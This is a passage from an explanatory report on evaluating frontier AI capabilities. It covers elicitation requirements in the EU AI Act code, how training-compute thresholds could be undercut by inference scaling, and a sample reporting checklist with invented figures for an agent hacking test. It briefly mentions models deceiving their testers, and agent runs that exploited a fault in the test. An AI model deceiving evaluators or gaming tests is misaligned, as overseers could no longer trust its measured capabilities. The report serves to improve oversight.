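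Benchmarks may also exaggerate the fall in cost. Epoch AI notes that small models trained to imitate larger ones tend to do especially well on benchmarks but be more brittle elsewhere. The cheapest model with a given score may therefore be less capable in practice than the expensive model that first reached it.

### What the rules require

The most detailed public rules on elicitation are in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code that developers can follow to comply with the EU's AI Act. The chapter covers the most advanced general-purpose models, and its drafters gave OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples.

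Developers who sign the code agree to use elicitation methods that are at least state of the art and that reduce the risk of underestimating a model or of the model deceiving its testers. The code lists further training and changes to test-time computation, scaffolds, tools and prompts as ways to do this. Evaluators have to match the skill of the people likely to misuse the model and test it in the way customers will use it.

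They also need enough computation for long runs, parallel runs and repeats, enough engineering support to find bugs and refusals that lower the scores, and access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. The code considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most tests. Developers usually have to bring in independent evaluators too, who should also get adequate time and resources.

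The passages on elicitation and resources give no figure in tokens or dollars. A fixed figure would soon be out of date, but without one, a developer and a regulator can disagree about whether 5 million tokens was "adequate". A success curve would help settle that. If the curve was flat at 5 million, the budget was probably large enough for that set-up. If it was still rising, the developer should have to explain why the test stopped there.

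The budget also matters for the code's exemption for "similarly safe" models. A developer can skip independent testing for a particular risk if the new model scores no higher than an accepted one on light benchmarks and there is no other sign of greater danger. But two models that score the same at 1 million tokens can score very differently at 50 million, so the comparison should include a large budget.

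Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective 8 July, covers risk reports, their redaction, the timing of outside reviews and the reviewers' access. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared developers' published tests with the EU code. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it credits Anthropic with using flexible token limits in hacking tests and reporting results for five attempts in some tests on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

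The system cards that developers publish with new models often compare an agent with a fixed human standard. METR cites the card for Opus 5, which lists AI research tasks with the scores people reached after set times, such as 8 or 40 hours. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 includes similar comparisons. Passing shows that the model can match that amount of human work on that task, but a failure is hard to interpret without knowing the agent's budget and how close it came to the standard.

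In a survey in Anthropic's card for Mythos Preview, 4 of 18 respondents thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher after three months of work on its scaffold. This is a small group's guess, and METR advises caution with such evidence, but it suggests how much elicitation might still be possible after the 20 business days in the EU code.

### Thresholds on training compute

Some rules use training computation to decide which models need scrutiny. Under the EU's AI Act, a model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ floating-point operations (FLOP), which are basic steps of arithmetic. MIRI's governance team has proposed an international agreement that would ban training runs above $10^{24}$ FLOP and supervise those between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ FLOP.

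Thresholds based on training compute are convenient because a regulator can apply them before a model exists. But they don't count the computation a user can add afterwards. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, published on Forethought's website, Toby Ord describes two ways this could undermine them. Somebody could make up for less training by letting the model reason for longer. Or a developer could have a model reason at length, then train a new model of similar size on the results, so that the new one does as well with less reasoning. Repeating this could produce a series of better models.

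Ruiloba Portilla's data are somewhat reassuring about the first route. On GPQA, the graduate-level science test, models trained with about $10^{24}$ FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens to reach the score that models trained with ten times as much compute reached with 111,300. Ruiloba Portilla puts the difference at a factor of about 25, but these two figures give about 14. If each tenfold gap in training compute takes 14 times as many tokens to close, a thousandfold gap would take about 3,000 times as many. With a factor of 25, it would take about 16,000 times as many. Scores would probably level off long before that.

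The exchange rate also varies with the task. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b took nine times as much computation to train as the smaller gpt-oss-20b. The larger model gained about five times as much from each extra token on a scientific programming test, but the smaller one gained more on a test of customer service conversations. A threshold on training computation may therefore work better for some dangers than for others.

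The second route is harder to dismiss. Ruiloba Portilla finds that developers increasingly train small models on very large amounts of text, producing models that need little compute to run and can therefore generate a lot of reasoning to train on. Ord's loop needs these conditions, but public data can't show whether any developer is using it. MIRI's proposal does include a separate ban on further training above $10^{23}$ FLOP.

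The EU code's drafters see the opposite problem. They wrote the code with 5 to 15 developers in mind, but cite estimates that hundreds of models will exceed $10^{25}$ FLOP within a few years. A training threshold seems most useful as a first filter for choosing which models to test, but it can't replace the tests. As people learn to get more out of a given amount of training, a regulator who relies on the threshold should lower it or also test models just below it.

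### A reporting checklist

The following example of a complete report uses the hacking test described earlier, in which an agent has to retrieve a hidden file from each of 40 servers. The figures are invented.

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Question | Can the agent break into small companies' servers in at least 80% of single runs? |
| Model and date | Exact model version, reasoning setting and dates of the runs |
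| Tasks and scoring | 40 new servers, none of them public; success means submitting the right file |
| Method | One scaffold with a terminal, a debugger and the agent's own notes |
| Attempts and feedback | Five separate runs per server; one submission per run; no correctness feedback |
| Budget | 50 million tokens per run, including text the model rereads |
| Results by budget | 18% of runs by 10 million tokens, 26% by 25 million, 30% by 50 million |
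| Uncertainty | 19% to 41% at 50 million tokens (95% interval, allowing for differences between servers) |
| Shape of the curve | Still rising at the cap, by about 13 points per tenfold increase |
| Reach | 22 servers broken into at least once, 16 of them at least twice |
| Failed runs | 84 reached the token limit, 54 ended earlier, 2 counted as failures for exploiting a fault in the test |
| Elicitation | 12 prompts tried on separate practice servers; no further training, no second scaffold |
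| Cost | 6 billion tokens in all, or $1,200 at $0.20 per million |

The answer is no, because even the top of the interval is far below 80%. But other rows matter to a company deciding how to protect its customers. An attacker who made five runs at each server would have got into 22 of the 40, or 55%, for at most $50 per server. With ten times the tokens per run, the single-run success rate might rise to about 43% if the slope held. The limit cut short 84 of the failed runs.

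The row on elicitation shows the next evaluator where to start. If the developer plans to publish the weights, the missing test of further training is a serious gap, and the result shouldn't count towards a decision to release them until somebody has run that test.
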